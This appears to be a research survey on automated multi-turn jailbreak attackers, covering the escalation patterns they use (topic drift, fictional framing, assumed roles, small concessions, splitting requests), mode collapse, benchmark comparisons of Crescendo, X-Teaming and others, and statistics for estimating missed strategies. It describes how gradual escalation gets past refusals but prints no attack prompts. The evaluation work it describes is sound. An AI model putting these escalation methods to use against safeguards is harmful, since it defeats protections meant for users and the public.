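# Strategy coverage and mode collapse in automated conversational attackers

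## What an automated conversational attacker is, and why its variety matters

An automated conversational attacker is a language model, or a program built around one, that converses with another language model and tries to get a harmful answer from it. Developers use these attackers for red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults before someone else does. Developers train chatbot models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malicious software. The models sometimes comply anyway, and researchers call an exchange that gets past the refusals a jailbreak. Human testers can look for jailbreaks, but they are slow and expensive, so a developer who wants to try several hundred harmful requests on every new version of a model will eventually automate the work.

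Much of the early work on automated attacks looked for a single message that would get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A conversational attacker uses several messages, each of which can look harmless by itself. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) counted 45 of these multi-turn methods in *SoK*, a review of the literature up to August 2026. Tests with these methods usually report the percentage of attacks that succeed. A low percentage may mean that the model resists attacks well, or only that the attacker kept trying the same thing.

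### Attacker, target and judge

A test involves three parties. The attacker writes messages, and the target (called the victim in some papers) is the model under test, which answers them. The judge, usually another language model or a classifier, decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker. The attacker starts with an intent, the harmful request it must get the target to fulfil. Most intents come from public lists such as AdvBench, which has 520.

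Each turn follows the same steps, which Li and colleagues set out formally. The attacker reads the conversation so far, keeps or changes its strategy, and writes a message that fits the strategy. The target replies with the whole earlier conversation in view, and the judge scores the reply against the intent. The attack succeeds and the loop stops once a score reaches a preset threshold. If the turn budget runs out first, the attack fails.

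*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing such attacks, makes one more part explicit, a controller that uses the latest score to choose what to do next. It can go on to the next turn, have the last message rewritten and resent, return to an earlier point in the conversation, or stop.

The attacker usually sees only the target's text, as an ordinary user would, and has no access to the model's internals or safety filters. Some attackers write all their messages in advance and send them regardless of how the target replies, while others compose each message after reading the last reply.

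The judge is part of the test, not part of the target's defenses. Li and colleagues distinguish it from the monitor that a deployed product may have to watch real conversations. Many attackers use the judge's scores to decide what to try next. A judge that mistakes a vague reply for a harmful one therefore inflates the count of harmful replies and can also steer the attacker towards messages that only produce more vague replies.

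### Intent, strategy and wording

The intent is the attacker's goal. The strategy is its general approach, such as wrapping the request in a story, and the wording is the text it sends. Zhang and colleagues separate strategy from wording in their framework. One module determines the path of the conversation and another writes the messages, so an experimenter can tell whether an improvement comes from the path or the writing.

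Variety is easy to miscount unless strategy is counted separately from wording and intent. An attacker that rephrases one fictional framing two hundred times produces two hundred wordings of one strategy. Moving to a new intent changes the text a great deal but may leave the strategy unchanged. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train a more varied attacker, found that a common measure of text similarity responds mostly to the intent and only weakly to the strategy.

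A strategy that unfolds over turns, from harmless requests towards the harmful one, is an escalation pattern. Five come up again and again:

- Gradual topic drift: the conversation begins on a harmless subject and moves by degrees to the harmful one.
- Fictional or hypothetical framing: the attacker asks for the harmful content as part of a story or a thought experiment.
- An assumed professional role: the attacker poses as someone, say a journalist or a researcher, whose work would explain the request.
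- Small successive concessions: the attacker obtains something minor and then asks for slightly more each time.
- Splitting a request into parts: the attacker asks separately for pieces that look innocent and puts the answers together.

One conversation can combine several of these. According to Li and colleagues, they all use earlier turns to change how the target interprets later ones. Many safeguards work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly. An attacker who escalates gradually never writes that message, or delays it until the target has accepted most of the premises. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks, some categories of attack that appeared benign in a single turn were substantially more effective over several. A tester who tries each strategy in one message and discards the weak ones can therefore lose strategies that work over several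 turns.

Existing collections of attacks represent the patterns very unevenly. For *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) assembled 48,339 jailbreak conversations to train a detector and sorted them into categories close to the five above. Their framing category, which covers both fiction and assumed roles, contains 24,392, about half. Another 9,839 are short conversations that push a little further each turn, 4,986 drift slowly from a harmless topic, and only 2,095, about 4%, split a request into parts. These counts reflect what the team gathered or wrote and do not show which patterns work best or which ones real adversaries prefer. Hu and colleagues also note that the public datasets they drew on each cluster around particular tactics. One consists mostly of assumed personas, and in another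 every conversation lasts exactly five turns. The team wrote synthetic conversations to fill some of the gaps.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of intents on which the attacker succeeds. ASR@1 allows one attempt per intent, while ASR@k allows k attempts and counts the intent as a success if at least one works. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), for example, an attacker wrote eight attacks for each intent. ASR@1 used only the first, and ASR@8 counted a success anywhere among the eight. If attempts were independent and every attempt had the same chance p of success, ASR@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

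Neither number measures which strategies the attacker used. Strategy coverage does this by measuring what share of the strategies that could work against a target the attacker tried during a test. Nobody has a complete list of those strategies, so testers can only estimate the share. It also depends on how finely they divide the strategies. Song and colleagues use seven broad categories to train their attacker and a dictionary of 397 finer ones to evaluate it.

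The number of named strategies can also understate how varied an attacker is. Zhang and colleagues compared an attacker that picked a new strategy from a list for each run with one that always used a single broad strategy, gradual escalation, and relied on randomness in its writing to vary its attacks. The single-strategy attacker reached a high success rate within a few runs, and the other eventually matched it. Gradual escalation is evidently broad enough to allow many different conversations, so one has to look at the attacks themselves to tell whether they are alike.

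Mode collapse is the narrowing of an attacker's output to a few near-identical attacks. It appeared in one of the first studies to use one language model to attack another, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The study used DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that newer systems have long superseded. Gopher wrote opening questions for a chat, a chatbot version of Gopher answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. The main experiment used single questions, and full dialogues came later in the paper. With no special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply.

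The team then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. The reward increased with the offensiveness of the chatbot's reply. Because such training can settle on a single high-reward output, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. At the strongest, the questions were about as varied and as hard for the chatbot as questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. By adjusting the penalty, the team could choose how much variety to give up for a higher success rate, at least within the range they tested.

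Better models still show this tendency. In Tava's three training runs, the spread of attacks on the same intent fell by more than a third while success kept rising. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. When training rewards only success, an attacker that has found one method that works earns nothing extra for finding a second.

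### Three strategies and three attackers

Suppose three strategies can work against a target. Fictional framing succeeds in 2% of attempts, topic drift in 30%, and splitting the request in 25%. The measured attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is then the average of these three rates, weighted by how often the attacker uses each strategy.

Attackers with different mixes of strategies can have very different success rates against the same target. An attacker that has collapsed onto fictional framing might use it 96% of the time and each of the other two strategies 2% of the time. Its success rate per attempt is 0.96 × 2% + 0.02 × 30% + 0.02 × 25%, or about 3%. An attacker that mixes the three evenly succeeds 19% of the time. An adversary who knows that topic drift works best, and uses nothing else, succeeds 30% of the time.

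Over ten independent attempts, the three figures grow to about 26%, 88% and 97%. More attempts help the collapsed attacker, but slowly. It needs twelve to match what the informed adversary achieves in one, and in about two thirds of ten-attempt series it uses only fictional framing. Its coverage over a whole benchmark would still look complete to a tester who only checked whether all three strategies appeared, because in 500 attempts it would use topic drift and splitting about ten times each.

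Independence is a generous assumption, because some intents are harder than others and an approach that has failed once on an intent is likely to fail on it again. At the opposite extreme, each strategy might always work on some intents and never on the rest. Fictional framing would work on 2% of intents, topic drift on another 30%, and splitting on another 25%, while no strategy would work on the remaining 43%. The success rates for a single attempt would stay the same, but those for ten attempts would change a good deal.

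| Attacker | One attempt | Ten independent attempts | Ten attempts if each intent yields to one strategy at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed (96% fictional framing) | 3% | 26% | 12% |
| Even mix | 19% | 88% | 56% |
| Topic drift only | 30% | 97% | 30% |

In the last column, the even mix beats the adversary who knows the best single strategy, topic drift, because repeating topic drift gains nothing and the mix reaches intents that topic drift cannot.

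Real tests seem to fall between the two extremes. Song and colleagues replayed attacks from Crescendo, a program that escalates gradually, against Claude Opus 4.6, which later Claude models have superseded. Crescendo succeeded on 7.3% of the AdvBench intents in one attempt and on 36.0% in ten. Independent attempts with equal chances would have given 53%. Repetition need not be the main cause of such a shortfall. The success rate of TROJail, a trained attacker, rose only from 44.8% to 65.8% with repeated attempts against Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta. Independent attempts with equal chances would have given over 99%. Yet by the team's measure, TROJail's attacks on AdvBench were more varied than those of any earlier attacker in the comparison. Some intents are harder than others, which probably explains much of TROJail's shortfall.

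### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

An attacker's expected success per attempt is a weighted average over the strategies it uses, so it can't exceed the success rate of the best one. An adversary could use only that strategy, or one that the test left out. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a lower bound on the target's vulnerability, if vulnerability means what a well-informed adversary could achieve with the same number of attempts. Perez and colleagues wrote in 2022 that if no test case elicits harmful behavior, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

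Apart from chance variation in the sample, the bound also holds only if the successes are real. Zhang and colleagues rescored attacks on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, using three judges instead of one. An attack built on small successive concessions had a success rate of 86.8% according to its own judge, but only 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. A lenient judge can push the measured rate above the true rate for the strategies tested, in which case it is no longer a valid bound.

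A collapsed attacker also skews the fixes developers make. Suppose the developer in the example trains the target on the attacks the test found, most of which use fictional framing, and this cuts that strategy's success rate from 2% to zero. The collapsed attacker's ASR falls from 3% to about 1%. The model appears almost three times as safe, although topic drift still works 30% of the time.

A collapsed attacker also distorts comparisons between models. A second target might have two of the rates swapped, so that fictional framing succeeds in 30% of attempts and topic drift in 2%. The collapsed attacker would then succeed in 29% of attempts against it and 3% against the original, although an informed adversary would succeed equally often against both. Actual models do differ in which strategies work against them. Among the successful attacks that Song and colleagues sorted by strategy, fictional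 framing was the most common against GPT-5-mini, and requests for step-by-step instructions against Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

The gap between a measured ASR and the real vulnerability depends on the strategies that the attacker rarely or never tries. In the example, the gap is 27 percentage points for a single attempt, and nobody could work that out from the 3% alone.

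## Five multi-turn attackers compared under equal budgets: MT-JailBench

Between April 2024 and April 2025, five research teams published conversational attackers that later papers have used as baselines: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming write several strategies for every intent, while the other three each follow one fixed strategy. Zhang and colleagues ran all five under the same limits in MT-JailBench. Their results help answer whether an attacker needs several different strategies.

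### What each attacker does

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduced Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless question related to the attacker's goal. Each later message builds on the target's last reply and asks for a little more, so the target supplies most of the harmful context itself. They tested the effect of this context on the older Llama 2 70B, using a request for profanity. The model was almost certain to comply when the final request referred only to the model's own earlier text, but the probability fell below 1% when the request explicitly named profanity. The automated version gives GPT-4 fixed instructions that describe the method and include examples of successful attacks. If the target refuses a message, the program deletes it from the conversation and tries another.

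*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model draft several series of messages in advance and pick one. The program sends the messages turn by turn and measures how close in meaning each reply comes to the attacker's intent. It moves on if the reply is closer than both the previous reply and the target's reply to the same message without the earlier conversation. Otherwise it rewrites the message or goes back a turn.

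Foot-in-the-Door takes its name from a finding in psychology that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, had an assistant model write a series of requests, twelve in the main experiments, each slightly more harmful than the last. When the target refuses a request, the program checks whether the target's previous reply did what the previous request asked. If it did, the program inserts an intermediate request. If not, it first asks the target to revise that reply to match the previous request.

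ActorBreaker, which some papers call ActorAttack, looks for people and things connected with the intent, such as a historical figure, a book or a social movement, and starts from those. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, sorted these "actors" into six types by whether they create, carry out, distribute, receive, facilitate or regulate the harmful thing. The attacker plans a series of questions that leads from the actor to the intent, and writes them by guessing the target's replies. In the main experiments it used three actors per intent and at most five messages per actor.

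*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four components, all built on language models. A planner writes fifty attack plans in five batches, and sees the earlier batches so that it does not repeat them. Each plan has a persona, a context, an approach and a planned course for the conversation. An attacker carries out a plan, a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5, and an optimizer rewrites a message when the score drops.

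### Why a fixed script repeats itself

If an attacker model gets the same instructions and examples on every run, its output can vary only because the intent changes, the model picks its words partly at random, or the target replies differently. The examples also reduce variety, because a model that has just read a few successful attacks tends to imitate their openings and pace. The target's replies add less variety to Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door than to Crescendo, because those two methods plan the conversation before it starts and only repair the plan afterwards.

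Ren and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, writing that the messages of Crescendo and Chain of Attack "could collapse to similar patterns". Their own attacker, ActorAttack, soon drew the same criticism. Weng and colleagues objected that both Crescendo and ActorAttack depend on fixed seed prompts written by people. Rahman and colleagues wrote that earlier multi-turn attackers, including ActorAttack, lack the strategic diversity of human testers. Each team made its criticism while presenting a replacement attacker.

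The evidence that generated strategies help is weaker than it looks. Ren and colleagues added their actor types one at a time, and success against GPT-4o rose from 44% with one type to 80% with all six. But they drew three actors from each type, so the number of conversations per intent presumably also rose, from three to eighteen. Eighteen actors of a single type might have done about as well. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety.

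Rahman and colleagues ran a similar test against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. Success rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty, then stayed there at fifty. They took this to mean that the attacker needs enough variety but gains little from further plans. Here, too, more plans meant more attempts. The percentages in that series all match whole numbers of intents out of 41, so 97.6% is probably 40 of 41. If so, only one intent was left to break, and the plateau is almost no evidence of how many strategies are useful.

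Newly written plans can also repeat a strategy. Every X-Teaming plan has a persona, and those in the samples that Rahman and colleagues print include a journalist, a museum curator and a retired fire chief. Someone sorting the plans by escalation pattern would put many of them under one heading, the assumed professional role.

### Five modules, two budgets and three judges

MT-JailBench breaks every attacker into the same five modules: strategy, writing, refinement (rewriting a message that has failed), flow control (the controller's choice of the next move), and the judge. Because the modules are interchangeable, an experimenter can combine one attacker's writing with another's flow control.

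| Attacker | Strategy | When it writes the messages | What guides its next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | During the conversation | Refusals |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | Beforehand | How close the reply is to the intent |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed | Beforehand | Refusals |
| ActorBreaker | Generated for each intent | Beforehand | Refusals |
| X-Teaming | Generated for each intent | During the conversation | The judge's score |

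A common test was overdue because published success rates for the same attacker vary widely. Against GPT-4o, Chain of Attack succeeded on 3% and 1% of the intents in the two benchmarks that Weng and colleagues used, and on 18.8% in the comparison by Ren and colleagues. In MT-JailBench, with a generous budget and its own judge, it reached 92.5%. Papers also give the same attacker different budgets. Russinovich and colleagues gave Crescendo ten runs of up to ten turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used twenty runs, each with up to ten turns and ten backtracks, and *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed eight turns and two backtracks.

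Zhang and colleagues took 159 intents from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 510 harmful requests, and used the same model, Qwen 2.5 32B, to write every attacker's messages. The targets in the main comparison were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3, all of which newer models have since superseded. Every conversation could last up to five turns. The larger of two budgets allowed up to 50 interactions with the target, where an interaction is one message and its reply. Under it, X-Teaming could use ten strategies and ActorBreaker five actors, each in a new conversation. The smaller budget allowed 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts, which left X-Teaming with one strategy and ActorBreaker with one actor.

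Two of the three judges, from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, give a yes-or-no verdict. The third uses a five-point scale adapted from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. Crescendo also used the five-point judge, instead of its original one.

### How the ranking changes

Against GPT-5, the four combinations of budget and judge gave these success rates, in percent:

| Attacker | 50 interactions, own judge | 10 interactions, own judge | 50 interactions, all three judges agree | 10 interactions, all three judges agree |
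|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo rises from last in the first column to second in the final one, although its rate barely changes. Limiting interactions cuts X-Teaming from 56.6% to 31.8% but leaves Crescendo near 24%. The other targets show the same contrast. X-Teaming loses 16 to 31 percentage points on each of the four, while Crescendo changes by at most about five points in either direction.

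Zhang and colleagues conclude that a success rate partly reflects how much the attacker was allowed to search. That seems right for X-Teaming, which lost nine of its ten strategies. Crescendo's stability is harder to interpret, because the larger budget gave it more retries per turn but never let it start a new conversation. In their original evaluation, Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each intent. Against GPT-4, a single run succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, and at least one of the ten runs succeeded on 98% of the intents. Crescendo evidently benefits from restarts as well, but MT-JailBench's main comparison did not allow them.

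The choice of judge matters even more for some attackers. The success rate of Foot-in-the-Door, which builds on small concessions, fell sharply on GPT-4o when all three judges had to agree. The same happens with 50 interactions against GPT-5, where the rate falls from 71.1% to 12.0%. Foot-in-the-Door's own judge appears to score its attacks especially high. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same attacks with the Chain of Attack judge, the success rate was less than half as high, although the two judges give similar rates for the other attackers. They suspect that a judge written for one attack tends to overrate that attack.

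The 12% may be too low, though, because an attacker stops once its own judge reports success. If a lenient judge ends the conversation early, a stricter one later scores an unfinished attack that might have gone further. The three judges also aren't independent. All of them ran on GPT-4o with different instructions, so they could share its mistakes.

With the small budget and all three judges, Crescendo comes first on GPT-4o and both Llama models, and X-Teaming comes first on GPT-5. On GPT-4o, the rates are 67.3% for Crescendo and 59.8% for X-Teaming, whereas Rahman and colleagues had listed 46% for Crescendo and 94.3% for their own attacker, X-Teaming. Crescendo's three leads are only 7 to 12 intents out of 159, so a second run might reverse one or more of them.

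The ranking also changes back if the attackers get 50 interactions. X-Teaming then leads on all four targets, with all three judges still in use. The small budget is fair in that it is the same for every attacker, but X-Teaming and ActorBreaker are distinguished by having several strategies, and a single conversation can use only one of them. The small budget therefore measures how well one strategy works on average. A tester who wants to know how many different weaknesses a target has would give the attacker time to try several strategies.

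### Which parts of an attacker matter

To find out which modules make Crescendo effective, Zhang and colleagues swapped them one at a time for those of the other attackers, with GPT-4o as the target. Replacing the module that writes the messages lowered success substantially. Changing refinement and flow control made a moderate difference, and some of X-Teaming's modules worked better than the originals. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attackers under the strict conditions, are also the only two that write each message after reading the target's last reply. Adapting to replies in this way may matter more than whether the strategy is fixed.

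Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's writing module with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX. They tested it on 21 targets with up to 20 interactions, no restarts and only the five-point judge. It beat both Crescendo and X-Teaming on 19 of the targets, including GPT-4o (84.3%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (82.4%).

The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo did best. Newer Claude models have since overtaken both. Against Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of the intents, compared with 3.1% for X-Teaming with one strategy per intent. A developer who had tested only with that configuration of X-Teaming would have reported that attacks on Sonnet 4.5 almost never succeed. On GPT-4o, the same configuration beat Crescendo by three points. An attacker's success rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly it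 will test another.

### Repeated sampling against a pool of strategies

Crescendo's success with one fixed strategy led Zhang and colleagues to ask whether a tester needs a pool of named strategies. They compared the writing modules of Crescendo and X-Teaming, giving both X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Each attacker had fifteen runs.

X-Teaming took a new strategy from a list for every run, while Crescendo kept a single strategy and relied on random sampling. Zhang and colleagues set Crescendo's temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, to 1.2, compared with the 0.5 that Russinovich and colleagues had used. After each run, the experimenters dropped the intents that the attacker had already broken, so later runs tested only the rest.

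Crescendo's success rate rose early and X-Teaming's eventually matched it, though some intents were not jailbroken in any of the fifteen runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that explicit strategy generation is not always necessary, and that a fixed strategy with random sampling "can still cover the attack space effectively".

The experiment supports the modest version of the claim, that a tester who only wants to break as many of these intents as possible can apparently do so by running a good fixed strategy repeatedly, without maintaining a list. It does not support the remark about covering the attack space, because it counted broken intents and not the strategies that broke them.

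The two curves would look much as they do even if neither attacker had any variety, because a difference in the chance of success per run can by itself produce an early rise and a late convergence. Suppose one attacker uses a single approach that works 30% of the time on every intent, and another uses a single approach that works 15% of the time. After three runs, they will have broken about 66% and 39% of the intents. After fifteen, they will have broken over 99% and about 91%.

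A developer can also learn very different things from two attackers with equal totals. Suppose each breaks 80 of 100 intents, but one always uses the same fictional framing, while the other uses four strategies, including that framing, that break 20 intents each. If the developer then trains the target until fictional framing no longer works, the first attacker's score falls to zero, while the second still has three strategies that broke 60 intents between them.

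Dropping broken intents makes the gap harder to see. The attacker never tries another strategy on an intent it has broken, so the experiment records at most one way of breaking each intent. Even if all fifteen of X-Teaming's strategies could break an easy intent, it would count only once. The totals also don't show whether the two attackers broke the same intents. If each had broken 130 of the 159, they could have had anywhere from 101 to all 130 in common.

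Even with one named strategy, Crescendo could produce more varied attacks in fifteen samples than fifteen named strategies that differ mainly in persona. Its instructions require the attacker to move gradually and build on the target's own words, but they don't specify how to approach the intent. One run might approach it through its history and another through a story. Because each message depends on the last reply, a small difference in the opening can also send two conversations in quite different directions.

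Zhang and colleagues offer a little evidence for this. They compared the messages each attacker wrote for the same intent in different runs. X-Teaming's opening messages varied slightly more than Crescendo's, but the difference nearly disappeared over whole conversations. They suggest that conversations which begin differently may converge as they approach the harmful request. However, similar wording does not establish that the strategies were similar. Sampling may have given Crescendo real variety, or X-Teaming's list may have been less varied than it appeared, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

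Another limitation is that the design changed two things at once. Crescendo and X-Teaming differ in where their variety comes from and in how well they write, and the module swaps had already shown that Crescendo's writing was the strongest of the five. Two further sets of runs would separate the effects. In one, X-Teaming's module would repeat a single plan fifteen times. In the other, Crescendo's module would receive a new named strategy for each run. If the named strategies succeeded on intents where fifteen repetitions had failed, that would show that explicit variety helps, and sorting the successful conversations by strategy would show which strategies worked.

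## Estimating how many strategies a test has missed

A tester who sorts an attacker's successful conversations by strategy might find twelve strategies, but can't tell from that count how many others would have worked. Ecologists have the same problem when they trap insects in a rain forest. They catch many individuals of a few common species, one or two of some rare ones, and none of others. Biostatisticians have developed formulas that estimate how many species are missing, mainly from the number of species caught only once or twice.

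Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these formulas to software testing. He worked on fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs for another program to expose faults. In his analogy each input is a captured animal, and its species is whatever the program does with it, for instance the path it takes through its code. The analogy extends to automated attackers:

| Ecology | Fuzzing | Red teaming |
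|---|---|---|
| Captured animal | Generated input | Successful attack |
| Species | Program behavior | Strategy |
| Identifying the species | Analysis of the program's run | Labelling by a judge |
| Animals in the area | Inputs the fuzzer can generate | Attacks the attacker can write |

Böhme's main hypothesis was that the rare species a fuzzer has already found carry information about those it hasn't, which are presumably rarer still. He tested this by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs.

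Researchers have since applied the same statistics to language models, though mostly not to attacks. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a model could name, including those it has not yet named, and counting these changes how models rank. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) is closer to red teaming because it bounds the probability of a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. In red teaming, Song and colleagues used rarefaction, a method from ecology, to compare attackers. Published uses of the other methods on attack strategies are hard to find, so the worked examples below extrapolate from software testing and do not follow an established procedure.

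### What counts as one strategy

The formulas need a label for every attack, and the labels depend on the tester's list of categories, or taxonomy. In their evaluation, Song and colleagues used a program to compare each of the attacker's messages with their dictionary of 397 strategies and pick the 20 entries closest in meaning. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, then chose the entries that applied and had to quote at least 15 characters of the message as evidence for each. A conversation could receive several labels, but each label counted only once, even if several turns used it.

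The copied passage makes a label easy to check, but the label can still be wrong. If the dictionary lacks a strategy, the judge can only file it under a similar entry or leave it out. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, warned of the same limit in fuzzing, where a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of vulnerability that the analysis can recognize.

Some dictionary entries also mix strategy with intent. One covers requests for suppliers or marketplaces of illicit goods, so an attacker will get that label more often when the intent is to obtain something, whatever approach it uses. Giving all attackers the same list of intents reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, because they may succeed on different intents.

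How finely the categories are drawn can matter more than any of this. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) shows this with text other than attacks, grouping pieces of text by how many words they share. Under a strict threshold, nearly every piece formed its own category, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 100%. Under a looser threshold, the same data gave finite totals of about 191 categories for one benchmark and 550 for another. Depending on the categories, a tester could conclude from the same conversations that the attacker has nearly exhausted its strategies or that it has barely started. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these statistics to conditions that a deployed system may encounter, also treats defining the categories as a key step.

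Very broad categories have the opposite weakness. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures coverage by how many of six threat categories an attacker activates. An attacker with one attack in each category gets the same score as an attacker with a hundred in each. Archive coverage, the share of filled cells in a predefined grid of attack types, has the same limitation.

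### Diversity between turns

A tester can avoid taxonomies by measuring how much the text itself differs. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, did this for the attacker's messages within a single conversation. An embedding model turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two messages is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A conversation's score is the average distance over all pairs of its messages, and an attacker's score is the average over its conversations. These are some of the results:

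| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Puzzle | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| Chain of Attack | 0.591 | 0.572 |
| Crescendo | 0.427 | 0.396 |
| ActorBreaker | 0.414 | 0.398 |
| X-Teaming | 0.341 | 0.330 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 0.213 | 0.218 |

Jigsaw Puzzle scores highest by a wide margin, although it hardly varies its approach. It cuts the request into fragments of a few characters, sends one per turn, and asks the target to put them back together. The fragments look different from each other because each has almost no meaning. Feng and colleagues point this out, but they also describe a high score as a sign that an attacker asks in a genuinely different way each turn. Foot-in-the-Door scores lowest because each request goes only slightly further than the previous one.

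The diversity score also doesn't indicate how often an attack succeeds. Against GPT-4o, Jigsaw Puzzle succeeded on 1.3% of the HarmBench intents in one attempt. SEMA, a trained attacker that writes its whole conversation in advance, succeeded on 62.9% with a diversity score of only 0.222.

A more basic problem is that this measure is calculated separately for each conversation, so an attacker could send the same varied script for every intent and still score high. Detecting mode collapse requires comparing conversations with each other, preferably after removing the intent from the embeddings, as Song and colleagues do.

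### Counting strategies fairly

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) proposed measures of how well a method finds several unique successful attacks. If the attacks are labeled by strategy, a tester can count the strategies, but a strategy that appears once gets the same weight as one that appears five hundred times.

The effective number of strategies takes frequency into account. It is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of attacks that use strategy i. When k strategies have equal shares, the effective number is k. The collapsed attacker in the earlier example, with shares of 96%, 2% and 2%, has an entropy of 0.196 and an effective number of about 1.2, compared with 3 for the attacker that mixed the three strategies evenly.

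Those are shares of attempts, and the shares of successes can be quite different. Because fictional framing rarely works in the example, the collapsed attacker's successes would be about 64% fictional framing, 20% topic drift and 17% splitting (rounded), which gives an effective number of about 2.5. A tester who labels only the successes would think the attacker is twice as varied as it is. To detect collapse, the tester should label the failures too. Successes are the right sample for finding out which strategies work against the target.

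Raw counts also favor attackers that succeed more often, just as a bigger catch tends to contain more species. Rarefaction removes this advantage by estimating how many strategies each attacker would have shown with the same number of successes. Suppose an attacker has 200 successful attacks, each using one of 12 strategies. The strategies appear 120, 36, 16, 10, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times, for an effective number of about 3.9. A random 50 of these attacks would contain about 7.3 strategies on average. Another attacker that shows nine strategies in only 50 successes has therefore found more variety for the same number of successes, despite its lower raw count.

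Song and colleagues used rarefaction, shuffling each attacker's successful attacks 80 times and averaging the number of different strategies seen after each additional attack. At equal numbers of successes, their own attacker showed 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded by newer models. Its higher success rate therefore can't explain the differences. The strategy labels came from a different taxonomy than the one used in training, so the attacker had not simply learned to satisfy the evaluation's categories.

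These ratios compare attackers with each other, so they don't measure how many strategies every attacker missed. There may be many. In the successful attacks that Song and colleagues sampled, the ten most common strategies accounted for only 47% to 55% of uses, depending on the target, and many rarer strategies made up the rest.

### Estimating what is still unseen

Good-Turing estimation estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen, which statisticians call the missing mass. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to I. J. Good's work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, which Good published in 1953.

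In the example, four strategies appear exactly once among 200 successful attacks, so the estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new strategy is 4/200, or 2%. If any one of the 200 attacks had come last, it would have shown a new strategy only if none of the other 199 used the same one. That is true of four of the 200, and the next attack should have roughly the same chance.

When the chance of a new strategy is 2%, the test may still have missed more than 2% of the strategies, because the missing ones may be numerous and individually rare. Chao1, which Böhme also uses, estimates the total number of strategies as S + f₁²/(2f₂), where S is the number observed, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here that is 12 + 4²/(2×2) = 16, so the test has probably missed four strategies and found 75%. *Blind-Spot Mass* describes Chao's estimator as a lower bound, so "at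 least about 16" is a safer reading.

Böhme also gives formulas for estimating what further testing would find. Another 200 successful attacks should reveal about 2.5 of the four missing strategies and lower the chance that the next successful attack uses a new strategy from 2% to about 0.7%. An attacker that succeeds in 3% of attempts would need about 6,700 more conversations to produce those 200 successes, and the tester can decide whether the expected finds justify the expense.

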